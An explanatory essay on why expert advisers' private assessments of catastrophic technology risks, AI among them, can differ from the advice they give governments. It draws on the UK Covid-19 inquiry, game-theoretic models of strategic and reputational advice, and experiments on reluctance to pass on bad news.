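# What expert advisers believe about catastrophic technology risks and what they tell governments

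## What the gap is and how a specialist's judgement reaches an official

Governments depend on specialists to judge risks that ministers and legislators cannot judge themselves, such as a reactor melting down, a cattle disease infecting people, or developers losing control of a very capable AI system. An adviser is any specialist who informs an official about such a risk, whether as an employee, committee member, witness or outside briefer. Officials are the ministers, legislators, regulators and civil servants who receive the advice, and their staff.

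What an adviser believes can differ from what an official hears. A specialist's private assessment is what they believe about a risk, as far as confidential or anonymous evidence shows it. Confidential advice is what the specialist tells officials privately. A public position is what the specialist, or their organisation, says on the record. In AI, for example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026 from Anthropic, a developer of some of the most capable AI models. Employees wrote to one another that he had merely made public what they had all been saying, Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*.

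### The people who advise

Among expert advisers, a chief scientist usually has the closest contact with ministers. The United Kingdom's Government Chief Scientific Adviser ranks with the most senior civil servants and advises the prime minister and cabinet, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the official inquiry's report on political decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the title alone does not guarantee influence. Scotland's chief scientific adviser works part-time, typically on secondment from a university, and Northern Ireland had no chief scientific adviser for its government as a whole. David Crossman, the Scottish Government's chief scientist for health, played no role in the pandemic response until March 2020. He told the inquiry he did not know whether he "would have had much traction" had he voiced his concerns more loudly.

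Standing committees give a collective view. Their members sit as individuals, not as delegates of an employer or profession, and the UK government's *Code of practice* for committees on food and health requires a member who puts forward an organisation's view to say so. The chair normally conveys the committee's advice, and other members may never speak to the minister. Under the government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, a minister who is inclined to reject the advice should normally meet the chair first.

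An expert witness answers questions from a legislature, a court or an inquiry, mostly in public, so colleagues and employers hear what the official hears. A company briefer works for the firm that makes the technology and may know of test results that nobody outside the firm has seen. The firm stands to gain or lose from the official's reaction. Advocacy groups press for a declared goal, so officials can discount what they say, and the groups' staff are aware of this discounting.

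### One estimate on its way to a minister

A hypothetical specialist in a government laboratory believes that a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with more than a million deaths within ten years if the safety rules stay as they are. Her private judgement has four parts (an event, a probability, a period and a condition), and any of them can be lost before the judgement reaches an official.

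She works in a team of five, and her colleagues put the probability at 5%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The team leader writes a report and gives the median, 2%. That is a reasonable choice, but an official who thought each of the five equally likely to be right should act on the mean, which is 3.8%. A range of 1% to 10% would have included her estimate. Without the range, a reader cannot tell that one member of the team put the probability at five times the reported figure, although nobody has hidden anything so far.

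The report then goes to a committee of twelve. Its members cannot agree on a number, so they agree to say that the risk "is low but cannot be excluded", which omits the probability, the period and the condition. Whether this is a failure depends on the text's purpose. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) complained that some of the evidence misunderstood "consensus" advice from SAGE, the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. It described the group's task as giving decision-makers a clear and accurate distillation of current knowledge in a form they can use. By that standard, a text that hides a disagreement is a poor distillation. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), the chair must ensure that members explore any significant divergence of opinion and, if they cannot reconcile it, that the minutes and other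 communications reflect it accurately. The hypothetical specialist can therefore expect a sentence recording that one expert put the risk much higher, provided that she or somebody else raised the point in the meeting, but the minister will see it only if somebody passes it on from the minutes.

Some committees report to other committees, which adds a step between the specialist and the official. Angela McLean, co-chair of SPI-M-O, a group of pandemic modellers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she sometimes presented the group's consensus to SAGE when her co-chair was absent (*23 November 2023*, 2023).

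Next, a civil servant condenses forty pages into one and writes, "The committee considers the risk low," leaving out the second half of the committee's sentence. Even if the numbers had reached the civil servant, the summary could have made the risk sound smaller without any arithmetic error. If the danger is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. "An annual risk of about 1%" is accurate but sounds far milder. If the next person drops the word "annual", the figure understates the ten-year risk by a factor of ten.

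Finally the chief scientist, who has ten minutes with the minister and a long agenda, says that nothing here needs a decision this year. The minister may well mistake this judgement about policy for one about probability. But an official can also use the oral briefing to ask what number the adviser has in mind and who disagrees with it, so a good briefing can restore what the summary left out. Hallett records that Patrick Vallance and Christopher Whitty, the UK's chief scientific adviser and England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, both said they could explain the reasons for their disagreements to decision-makers.

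The same chain can also inflate an estimate. A civil servant who wants the minister's attention may take the top of the team's range and write "up to 10%". The minister may then repeat 10% as the team's finding, even though four out of five members thought the risk was lower.

### Where a gap can open

If a specialist believes the risk of a catastrophe is 10% but tells officials in a closed meeting that it is 2%, there is a gap between belief and confidential advice. This kind of gap is the hardest for officials to correct, because they expect specialists to say in closed meetings what they could not say elsewhere.

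A gap between a specialist's confidential advice and public position does less harm to the minister who receives the advice than to people who hear only the public position. Suppose the specialist puts the risk at 10% in the minister's office but tells a journalist that the authorities have the matter under control. The minister has heard the 10% estimate, but legislators, other departments and foreign governments may have only the interview to go on.

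The few specialists whom officials hear may also hold different views from the field as a whole, even if each of them is candid. According to the inquiry summary posted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), SAGE found its participants through existing networks and professional connections, and relied on people who could free up time from their normal jobs. If the median estimate of a risk is 5% in the field but 1% among the dozen specialists on the committee, a faithful report of the committee's view still misleads the minister about the field. Selection can also raise the committee's estimate, since people who think a danger is grave are more likely to spend a career on it and to accept an invitation to advise about it.

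### Ways of altering a judgement

An adviser who believes the risk of a disaster is 10% can lie to a minister and say it is 1%. Lying is risky because a later document can expose it, and there are easier ways to hide the estimate. She can omit it, briefing the minister on the technology's costs and timetable without mentioning a possible disaster. She can soften the warning by saying that the risk of a serious accident "deserves attention" when she thinks it should stop the programme. She can also use a vague phrase such as "a real possibility", which may mean 10% to her and 1% to the minister without either of them noticing the difference.

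Substitution is harder to spot because everything the adviser says is true. She expects ridicule for talking about a million deaths, so she talks about fraud, lost jobs or foreign competition, which she also believes are risks and which officials already take seriously. The official doesn't hear about the mass deaths that worry her, and may choose a remedy that does nothing to prevent them.

The gap does not include honest disagreement or a change of mind. The team's median fell below 10% because four colleagues thought the risk was smaller, and they may have been right. If the specialist hears a good argument in committee and lowers her own estimate to 4%, an official who hears 4% has heard what she believes. Observers can't tell from her revised figure alone whether she was persuaded or gave way, but they can find out by asking her again in confidence some weeks later. If she still says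 10%, she gave way; if she says 4%, she was probably convinced, though perhaps more by the number of people who disagreed with her than by their evidence. An adviser may also stay silent on a matter because it is outside the committee's remit.

Advisers also overstate risks. A grave estimate can bring funding and attention, and an adviser who misses a disaster usually suffers more for it than one who raises a false alarm. A company may want officials to think its product is powerful. All the methods above can be used to overstate a risk. An adviser can say 10% while believing 2%, leave out the reassuring results, or choose an alarming phrase that makes no definite claim. A gap between belief and advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the true danger is greater than officials think.

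### Terms for social pressure

Self-censorship means holding back a view one believes is relevant because one expects bad consequences from stating it. In *Self-censorship in academia*, a paper for the Council of Europe, Kováts and Rónay include moderating one's speech against one's own preferences, so softening a view counts as well as staying silent. They limit the term to cases where no law or other formal obstacle prevents someone from speaking, so it doesn't cover a chief scientist who keeps a classified figure from a journalist.

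Preference falsification goes further, because the person puts forward a view that is not their own. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* gives the economist Timur Kuran's definition, which contrasts the preference people convey to others with the one they would express without social pressure. Kuran also modelled how such concealment can last for years and then collapse once enough people pass their personal thresholds for speaking out. An adviser who misstates a probability is misstating knowledge more than preference. Kuran called this knowledge falsification and thought the two usually go together, since anyone who pretends to favour a policy needs facts that fit the pretence.

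Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport, who described it in 1924, and the term to a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had found that most white members of American college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out, believing that they were in the minority. The review also covers the psychologist Irving Janis's work on small, cohesive groups, whose members can each suppress a doubt because everyone else appears to agree, a risk in any committee of twelve.

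The error can also make a group look more radical than it is. At Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, and the researcher attributed this to a vocal minority. A few loud pessimists could similarly lead specialists in a field to overestimate how pessimistic their colleagues are.

*The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains that demonstrating pluralistic ignorance requires measuring both what people believe and what they think others believe. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* measured both among 3,653 adults in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how many people shared pro-climate views, by amounts that ranged from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true figures had little effect, though it may have made them slightly more willing to express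 such views, so correcting the mistake may not be enough to make people speak.

The Overton window originally meant the range of policies that a politician can back at a given time without losing popular support. *Lehman Talks Overton*, from the Mackinac Center, the think tank where Joseph Overton devised the idea, says that people often misuse the term. In looser use, it covers any position that someone can state in politics without losing standing. The original sense concerns policies, not facts, but stating a fact can imply a policy. A specialist may keep quiet about a 10% risk estimate because the obvious response, a ban, would strike the minister as absurd.

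### What evidence can show about belief

Researchers cannot observe a specialist's beliefs directly, so they have to infer them. Even an answer to an anonymous questionnaire is a statement to somebody, and a person who has never had to give a probability may make one up on the spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Which incentives would lead an honest adviser to shade a warning | Whether real advisers face those incentives or respond to them |
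| Experiments | How a known estimate changes as people reword it and pass it on | Whether specialists do the same with careers at stake |
| Changes in committee rules | Whether members speak differently once outsiders can read the record | What the members believed, before or after |
| Anonymous surveys, and expert elicitation (a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists one by one) | Estimates given under less social pressure | The views of those who declined; what respondents tell officials |
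| Assessment reports set against outcomes | Whether official texts erred mostly in one direction | Whether their writers knew better at the time |
| Internal documents | What specialists wrote before anyone knew how things would end | Doubts that nobody put on paper |
| Public inquiries | Who told whom what, and when | How far hindsight and fear of blame colour the testimony |
| Legislative testimony and insiders' remarks | The exact public position, sometimes beside a private one | Whether the insiders who talk are typical |

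Inquiries and internal documents record many advisers who said too little and few who said too much. This record is biased, because governments investigate disasters but seldom look into warnings that came to nothing.

Surveys have a similar problem. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) asked about ten controversial conclusions in social science. The more confident professors were that these conclusions were true, the more self-censorship they reported, so open debate would make the conclusions look less widely believed than they were. Tenured professors were as afraid of the consequences as untenured ones. Only 470 of the 4,603 people invited, about one in ten, answered any of the questions. The sample closely resembled the profession in age, gender, rank and politics, but Clark and colleagues thought it was almost certainly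 not perfectly representative, because many professors censor themselves on these topics. The conclusions concerned subjects such as sex and race differences, which carry a different stigma from a forecast of disaster, and the professors were not advising a government. Some academics clearly do censor themselves, but finding out how common this is among advisers on dangerous technologies would require evidence from those advisers.

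## Formal models: why an honest adviser may soften a warning

Economists use game theory to study advice. They specify what an adviser knows, what an official can do and what each of them wants, then look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. Most of these models treat advice as cheap talk, meaning that sending a message brings no reward or penalty in itself and the official cannot verify what it says. Economists have used the models to find motives that would distort advice even if everyone involved meant well, and to work out the direction of the distortion. The models cannot show how often real advisers distort their warnings.

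### Why a small disagreement makes advice vague

Formal models usually start with an adviser who knows more than the official and wants a slightly different decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that such an adviser reports only a rough range rather than the exact figure.

In the textbook version of their model, the right level of precaution is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The adviser knows the number and the official doesn't. She sends a message, and he chooses a level of precaution. His loss is the square of the distance between his choice and the right level, so an error of 0.2 gives him four times the loss of an error of 0.1. Her loss has the same form, but she would always like 0.05 more precaution than he would. He knows about this bias.

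If the official took every report at face value, the adviser would say 0.45 when the right level was 0.40 and get exactly what she wanted. He would soon learn to discount her figures, she would inflate them further, and exact reports would lose their meaning. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favours military intervention. He tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without saying that he is an interventionist.

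The adviser can still give a credible rough report by saying which band the number falls in, provided the bands have the right widths. At the border between two bands, she must be indifferent between naming the lower and the higher one. If the bands were equally wide, she would prefer to name the higher one there, because the official's response to it would be closer to what she wants. The higher band must therefore be wide enough that the official's response to it overshoots what she wants by as much as the response to the lower band falls short. With these payoffs, each band must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2.

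At most three bands fit. Their widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 when w is about 0.13. Four bands would need a total width of at least 1.2.

| Message | Right level of precaution | What the official chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

"High" covers more than half the scale and is four times as wide as "low". An adviser who knows that the right level is 0.95 has no credible way to say so, and the official responds exactly as he would if it were 0.50. She has not lied, but her message is vague because he knows she would exaggerate if he believed precise figures. For an adviser who wants 0.05 less precaution than the official, the bands are reversed, with cut-offs near 0.53 and 0.87. Such an adviser, perhaps a briefer from the company that makes the technology, can report great danger quite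 precisely, but "low risk" then covers more than half the scale.

This hurts both sides. The official's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if he had no advice and zero if he knew the truth. The adviser gains nothing from her bias, because the official's choices are right on average, and her loss is also about 0.016 higher than if he knew the truth. Before learning the facts, she would promise to report them exactly, but he would have no reason to believe her. He would do better to let her decide, because he would then always get 0.05 too much precaution, a squared error of only 0.0025.

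The more the adviser and the official disagree, the less she can tell him. With a bias between 1/12 and 1/4, she can convey only "low" or "high", and from 1/4 upwards she can convey nothing. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the official ignores the adviser and she therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful. Sobel notes in a later survey, *Signaling Games* (2007), that this can happen even when the two have identical interests. The main theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

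Unlike the officials in this model, real officials seldom know an adviser's bias exactly. Real risk estimates also have several parts, not just one number, and lying can trouble an adviser's conscience or damage her career if a document later exposes her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older family of models in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A company briefer with a file of test results is closer to the older models, while a specialist whose 10% estimate rests on her own judgement is closer to cheap talk, because nobody can check what she really thinks.

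Vague advice does not prove that advisers are behaving strategically either, since a committee that cannot agree on a number will also settle for a vague phrase. Finding that advisers known to favour precaution are vaguest about high risks, and those known to favour speed are vaguest about low ones, would be better evidence.

### Fear of looking biased

Advice can fail even when the adviser and the official want the same thing. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagined a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, only to keep her influence over later decisions.

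His model has two successive decisions. Before each, the adviser receives a private signal, which can be wrong, about the state of the world. She makes her report, the official acts, and then everyone learns the truth. The adviser may be unbiased and share the official's aims, or biased and want the same decision regardless of the facts. The official doesn't know which kind he has hired, so he judges her by what she says and what turns out to be true.

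To apply this to warnings, suppose that the biased advisers are alarmists who sound the alarm every time, as they would if they cared mainly about the present decision. Danger and safety are equally likely, 70% of advisers are unbiased, and their signals are right 80% of the time. If 1,000 advisers face a real danger, 560 of the 700 unbiased ones see it and sound the alarm, and so do all 300 alarmists. Unbiased advisers make up 560 of the 860 who warn, so a correct warning lowers the official's belief that the adviser is unbiased from 70% to 65%. If there is no danger, 140 unbiased advisers wrongly sound the alarm alongside the 300 alarmists, and the belief falls to 32%. Only unbiased advisers give reassurance, so reassurance raises the belief to 100%, even if a disaster follows.

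An adviser who gives a warning therefore loses some trust, whether or not the warning proves right. The warning also raises the official's estimate of the danger only from 50% to 66%, whereas one from a fully trusted adviser would raise it to 80%.

Whether an unbiased adviser keeps quiet about a danger signal depends on how much the later decision matters. If losses are squared errors, as in Crawford and Sobel's example, Morris's formulas give her a gain of 0.34 on the present decision from reporting the signal, and an expected loss of about 0.016 on the next one from reduced trust. On these numbers, the wish to be heard later is a weak reason for silence, because the next decision would have to matter about 22 times as much as the present one before she preferred to hide the danger.

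The incentive to stay silent becomes stronger if the official expects silence. Suppose he believes that unbiased advisers report only half of their danger signals, while alarmists behave as before. An alarm is now more likely to have come from an alarmist, and even a correct one lowers his trust from 0.70 to 0.48. It also has less effect on his estimate of the danger, which is 40% after reassurance and only 61% after an alarm. Silence is now the adviser's better choice if the next decision matters at least about five times as much as the present one. An adviser who would speak up if officials expected candour may therefore stay quiet where they expect caution. Morris proved that if the later decision is important enough, the official learns nothing about the danger or the adviser. Morris therefore called the attempt to look unbiased self-defeating.

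This complete breakdown is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which can be true even when the warning is of catastrophe. An adviser may believe that a disaster would be enormous but think that this month's meeting will change little and that one in two years may settle the matter. She would then save her credibility for later. She may also want to protect her reputation for the sake of a promotion, a research grant or a political career. Morris's results for the first decision hold whatever her reason for valuing her reputation, and for many people a job is worth more than a slight gain in future influence.

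The adviser's problem is worse when disasters are rare. If danger is present in only 5% of cases and her signal is 80% accurate, she will be right only 17% of the time when she sees signs of danger. Most of her honest warnings will look like false alarms, which reduce the official's trust in her the most. Often nobody learns whether a warning was accurate, because officials took precautions or because a 10% risk did not come to pass. In the original example, a warning like this lowers the official's trust to 0.54.

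Officials might suspect the opposite bias. If they think that some advisers always play danger down, all the numbers change places.

| What the adviser says and what happens | Trust if officials suspect alarmism | Trust if officials suspect complacency |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, and the danger is real | 0.65 | 1 |
| Alarm, and there is no danger | 0.32 | 1 |
| Reassurance, and there is no danger | 1 | 0.65 |
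| Reassurance, and the danger is real | 1 | 0.32 |

An unbiased adviser suspected of complacency has a reason to exaggerate. A scientist paid by an industry, for example, may warn of a danger on thin evidence to show that she is independent. One who once belonged to a campaign group may instead soften a well-founded warning so that she seems balanced. An adviser may do both if ministers suspect her of alarmism and journalists suspect her of covering up for ministers, because she then has a reason to be calmer in private than in public.

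Morris was explicit about what his result depends on. If the official suspects both biases equally and there are only two possible signals, unbiased advisers can tell the truth. With more possible signals, messages cluster in the middle, which may explain phrases such as "low but cannot be excluded". An adviser who can prove afterwards what she saw can also tell the truth, so the model applies to expert judgement and not to documents or measurements. Unbiased advisers are also more likely to be candid if they value telling the truth for its own sake, as many scientists probably do. The official in the model knows that advisers soften their warnings and allows for it, so he loses information but does not systematically underestimate the danger, whereas a real minister who took softened advice literally would.

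Officials may still benefit from judging advisers by what they say. Morris identified two benefits. Biased advisers behave better when they have a reputation to protect, and officials gradually learn whom to trust. Depending on the values assumed in the model, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from warnings that unbiased advisers hold back.

Some evidence supports the assumption that people judge experts' motives by their opinions. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that scientists' political posts on Twitter made the public, especially people with opposing politics, see them and their research as less credible. The 128 scientists they surveyed knew about this penalty and broadly agreed that scientists should avoid political statements outside their expertise. The study covered political opinions and the general public, so it does not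 show how heavily officials apply such a penalty to warnings about risk.

*Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) showed that an unpopular warning can be insincere even when giving it harms the adviser's standing. The paper added a third decision to Morris's model, and a third kind of adviser who always reports truthfully. Biased advisers then have a reason to imitate these truth-tellers, whom officials always believe. For example, an alarmist would sometimes say "no danger" when there is none, to look like a truth-teller. Once enough alarmists do this, an unbiased adviser who thinks strategically can set herself apart from them by sounding an alarm that she knows to be false. Officials pay her little attention on the second decision, but they trust her more on the third.

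This false alarm never happens when there are only two decisions. Chen and Ishida proved that it can happen with three if the official thinks the adviser is very likely a blunt truth-teller and the third decision matters enough. They also constructed cases where it happens without those conditions. They found that the false alarm can do some good, because officials learn earlier whom to trust. Their result is a reason not to take a shocking forecast in itself as a sign of honesty, but it gives no grounds for thinking that most such forecasts are insincere.

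### Fear of looking incompetent

An adviser may worry more about seeming incompetent than about seeming biased. A correct warning then improves her reputation, but she cannot be sure that her warning will be correct.

Suppose that half of all advisers are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the other half do no better than a coin toss. None of them knows which group she belongs to. The danger is present in 10% of cases, and an adviser sees signs of it. Since the average adviser is right 70% of the time, the chance that the danger is real is now about 21%, twice what it was before, and the official she advises would want to know that. If he takes reports at face value, a report that proves correct raises his belief that she is able from 50% to 64%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 17%. A report of danger will probably be wrong, so she can expect his belief to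 average about 26% if she reports danger, compared with about 54% if she reports none. An adviser who cares only about looking able will therefore say what everyone already expected, that there is no danger.

Ottaviani and Sørensen set out a general theory of this behaviour, which they call reputational cheap talk, in *Professional Advice*. It applies to catastrophic risks because the expected answer to "will this cause a disaster this year?" is nearly always no. In the example, the problem arises because the adviser has to say "danger" or "no danger". If she could report a 21% chance, and the official judged her by how well her probabilities matched events over many forecasts, she would have no reason to hide what she saw. That remedy needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which specialists in rare disasters do not have.

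In a committee, the expected answer often comes from whoever spoke first. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore important information of their own. An adviser who hears three colleagues call a risk low is in a similar position, because being wrong alone would make her look worse than sharing the blame for a mistake they all made.

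Scharfstein and Stein argued that this herding requires able people's information to be more alike than other people's, so that agreement is a sign of ability. In a comment with the same title, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that the original model produces herding without that assumption, except in degenerate cases, so the result applies more widely. Chen and Ishida cite several models with the opposite effect, in which talented people know that they are talented and contradict the majority to show it. A committee's most confident member may therefore overstate her disagreement while the less confident members hide theirs. Economists have applied similar reasoning to committees that must publish their deliberations and to experts who advise anonymously.

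An adviser may defer to a superior even without a committee. In the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men", as Chen and Ishida summarise it, workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm can evaluate them only subjectively. A supervisor with no objective measure of a subordinate's work has to compare it with her own beliefs, so the subordinate looks competent when he reports what she already thinks and careless when he reports a surprising truth. The theory fits a team that estimates the chance of a once-in-a-century accident unusually well, because the team has no results to point to, as bridge designers do when their bridges stand. The pressure always runs towards the supervisor's opinion, so subordinates will overstate the danger to a frightened supervisor and understate it to a relaxed one.

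Advisers can also protect their reputations by leaving things out. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies 2022) starts from the position of public health officials early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the science was unsettled. In its model, an expert can give a simple rule ("take the action") or a conditional one ("take the action only if this condition holds"). The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, and he doesn't know whether he is. With the same figures as in the example above, the simple rule is right half the time and the conditional rule 70% of the time. But if he gives the conditional rule, his reputation for competence rises from 50% to 64% if it works and falls to 17% if it fails, whereas simple advice leaves it at 50% either way.

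On average the conditional rule leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, so he drops the condition if the possible fall worries him more than the possible rise attracts him and his reputation matters enough to him compared with being right. In one of Davies's examples, an expert with a 25% chance of being competent drops it once a perfect reputation is worth about three times as much to him as giving correct advice on this occasion. The public can't tell that he has done so because it doesn't know which conditions he could have mentioned. An estimate can therefore lose its condition before it reaches an official even without hurried summarising. This does not always make the risk sound smaller, since the simplified advice may be "avoid this technology".

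Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, described conditions under which the most eminent advisers are the least outspoken, even though they could most easily survive a mistake. In their model, an adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Officials always accept a safe recommendation, which reveals nothing about her ability. They accept a risky one more often if she is eminent, and then everybody sees whether it worked.

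The adviser recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above a threshold of L / (G + L), where G is the reputation she gains from a visible success and L is the reputation she loses from a visible failure. A junior adviser who would lose twice as much from a failure as she would gain from a success needs a 67% chance of success. An eminent adviser has little reputation left to gain and more to lose. If she would lose six times as much as she would gain, she needs an 86% chance. A bonus for success lowers the threshold. If the junior adviser received a bonus worth as much to her as the reputational gain, she would need only a 50% chance.

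The result depends on the assumption that failures become relatively more damaging as reputation rises, and Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which the relationship reverses. The effect on advice also depends on the government's default, because "safe" in this model means the default that nobody will question, not the course that protects the public. If the default is to let a technology proceed, the bold recommendation is to stop it, and an eminent adviser will want stronger evidence than a junior one before recommending that. If the default is to withhold approval, as with a new medicine, an eminent adviser will be slow to recommend approval and will err towards too much precaution.

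The model fits catastrophic risks poorly in one respect. It assumes that following the default reveals nothing, but if an adviser follows it and a disaster occurs, people will ask why she did not speak up. The more likely she thinks such a disaster is during her career, the weaker her reason to stay with the default.

### Waiting for others to speak

Each of these models concerns what an adviser expects officials to think of her. Kuran's threshold model adds the effect of other people speaking out. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be speaking out before she joins them, and it depends on how strongly she feels and what she stands to lose.

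Suppose ten specialists all privately believe that a technology is dangerous, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first specialist speaks, which is enough for the second, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second specialist's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because a new mortgage makes her more cautious, the first still speaks but the other nine stay silent, because each of them now needs at least two others to speak first. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten still believe the technology is dangerous.

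An official who judged expert opinion by counting public warnings would conclude in one case that the specialists were unanimous and in the other that only a lone eccentric was worried. Even a confidential survey of beliefs would not help predict which would happen, because both groups would give the same answers. Researchers would have to ask each person how many others must speak out before they would join them, and people may not know that until they face the choice.

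For the same reason, the theory is hard to test. People's thresholds become visible only when they cross them, and after a wave of warnings anyone can claim to have agreed all along. The chain reaction also requires people to see one another speak, so a specialist's warning in a closed meeting may influence the minister but cannot embolden colleagues who never hear of it.

Thresholds for speaking out can be high even where punishment is rare. Burgess (2025) says in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think* that far more academics at American universities censor themselves than are censored by others, but accepts that self-censorship may sometimes be rational for their careers. If many of them overestimate the danger of speaking, a few people who speak and suffer no harm could lower thresholds across a field.

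Pressure to speak out can also produce insincere warnings. Once nine specialists are speaking out, the tenth may join them because her silence has become conspicuous, even if she thinks they are wrong. An official who hears all ten warnings cannot tell how many are sincere.

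## Experiments on reporting chains and on words for probability

Summaries and vague phrases can weaken a warning on its way to a minister, even if nobody handling it is protecting a reputation. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing what people received with what they passed on, or what a writer meant with what readers understood.

### What each handover removes

Suppose an engineer tests 20 safety valves and one sticks. The true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 25%, but she reports "about 5%". Her manager, whose standard allows 5%, writes that the valves meet the standard, and the department tells the minister that they are sound. Each statement is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the minister cannot tell that the assurance is based on a test of 20 valves.

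March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipient cannot check the reasoning, so whoever draws the conclusion gains influence over the decision. Governments could not work without this practice, since no minister has time to read test logs, but the doubts tend to be left out along with the evidence.

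The economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, whose *A Theory of Bureaucracy* appeared in 1964, considered how such losses add up in a hierarchy. If a message goes through six handovers and each official passes on half of what he receives, the person at the top gets about 1.6% of the original. If each passes on 90%, just over half reaches the top.

This calculation measures only the quantity of information lost. Halving a 64-page report six times leaves one page, but that page may contain everything the minister needs. The calculation also assumes that the message takes a single route and that nobody asks for the missing parts. Asking is harder in a large organisation, according to an Econlib essay on information in bureaucracies, because the decision-maker does not deal directly with the experts.

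Small changes to a number add up in the same way. If a specialist puts a risk at 20% and officials at four successive levels each lower the figure by a fifth, it falls to 16%, then 12.8%, then about 10%, and reaches the minister as about 8%. None of the four changes would look like deceit. Exaggeration also adds up, so a 5% estimate that four people in turn raise by a quarter reaches the minister as about 12%.

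A minister who knew about the shading could undo it only if he also knew its size. If he thought that each level had cut the figure by a third, he would "correct" 8% to about 41%, twice what the specialist believed. If some officials shade upwards and others downwards, the changes partly cancel out, so a long chain is most misleading when everyone in it shades the same way. Tullock expected officials to do so because government offices have no profits by which to judge staff, so supervisors reward things like flattery and popularity, according to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*. His argument resembles Prendergast's theory of "yes men".

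### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists have found that people hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no career at stake. In experiments published in 1970 by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, students learned that another participant, Glen, should phone home at once about either good or bad news. When Glen, who was working with the researchers, arrived, the students were more likely to tell him what kind of news it was if it was good. According to a summary by Vaswani (2014), all but one delivered the message after Glen prompted them. This suggests that people may share much of what they hold back if asked directly.

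Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, their design was meant to rule out other explanations, including the recipient's earlier behaviour towards the messenger, any working relationship between them, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering the message. A civil servant briefing a minister faces all of these, so she may be more reluctant to deliver bad news than the students were.

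Later studies found the same reluctance to pass on bad news but supported different explanations for it. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports an experiment with 165 pairs of women, in which one told the other good or bad news. The reluctance appeared with close friends as well as strangers, and a wish to make a good impression fitted the results better than concern for the listener's feelings did. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people that pointed instead to a private fear of distressing the recipient. Participants were no less reluctant by text message or email than face to face, so asking officials to put bad news in writing may not be enough to make them pass it on.

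The reluctance also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt as if someone had lost them. Each carried good or bad news for the addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. The people who found the cards did not know the addressee and had nothing to fear from him. In every city except Madrid, they were less likely to send on bad news than good, but only if the news was important.

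These messengers had no duty to deliver the news, whereas reporting dangers is part of an adviser's job. The closest early study of people at work is William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), which covered 52 pairs of managers and their superiors in three American companies. Read asked both members of each pair how difficult various problems were for the subordinate, and treated agreement as a sign that the subordinate reported accurately. They agreed less when the subordinate was keen on promotion, though this effect was weaker if he trusted his superior. Read could not show that ambition made subordinates hold back, and two people can disagree about a problem they have discussed openly. But his result, which comes from managers with real careers at stake, fits the models in which advisers protect their careers.

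### Surveys of government scientists

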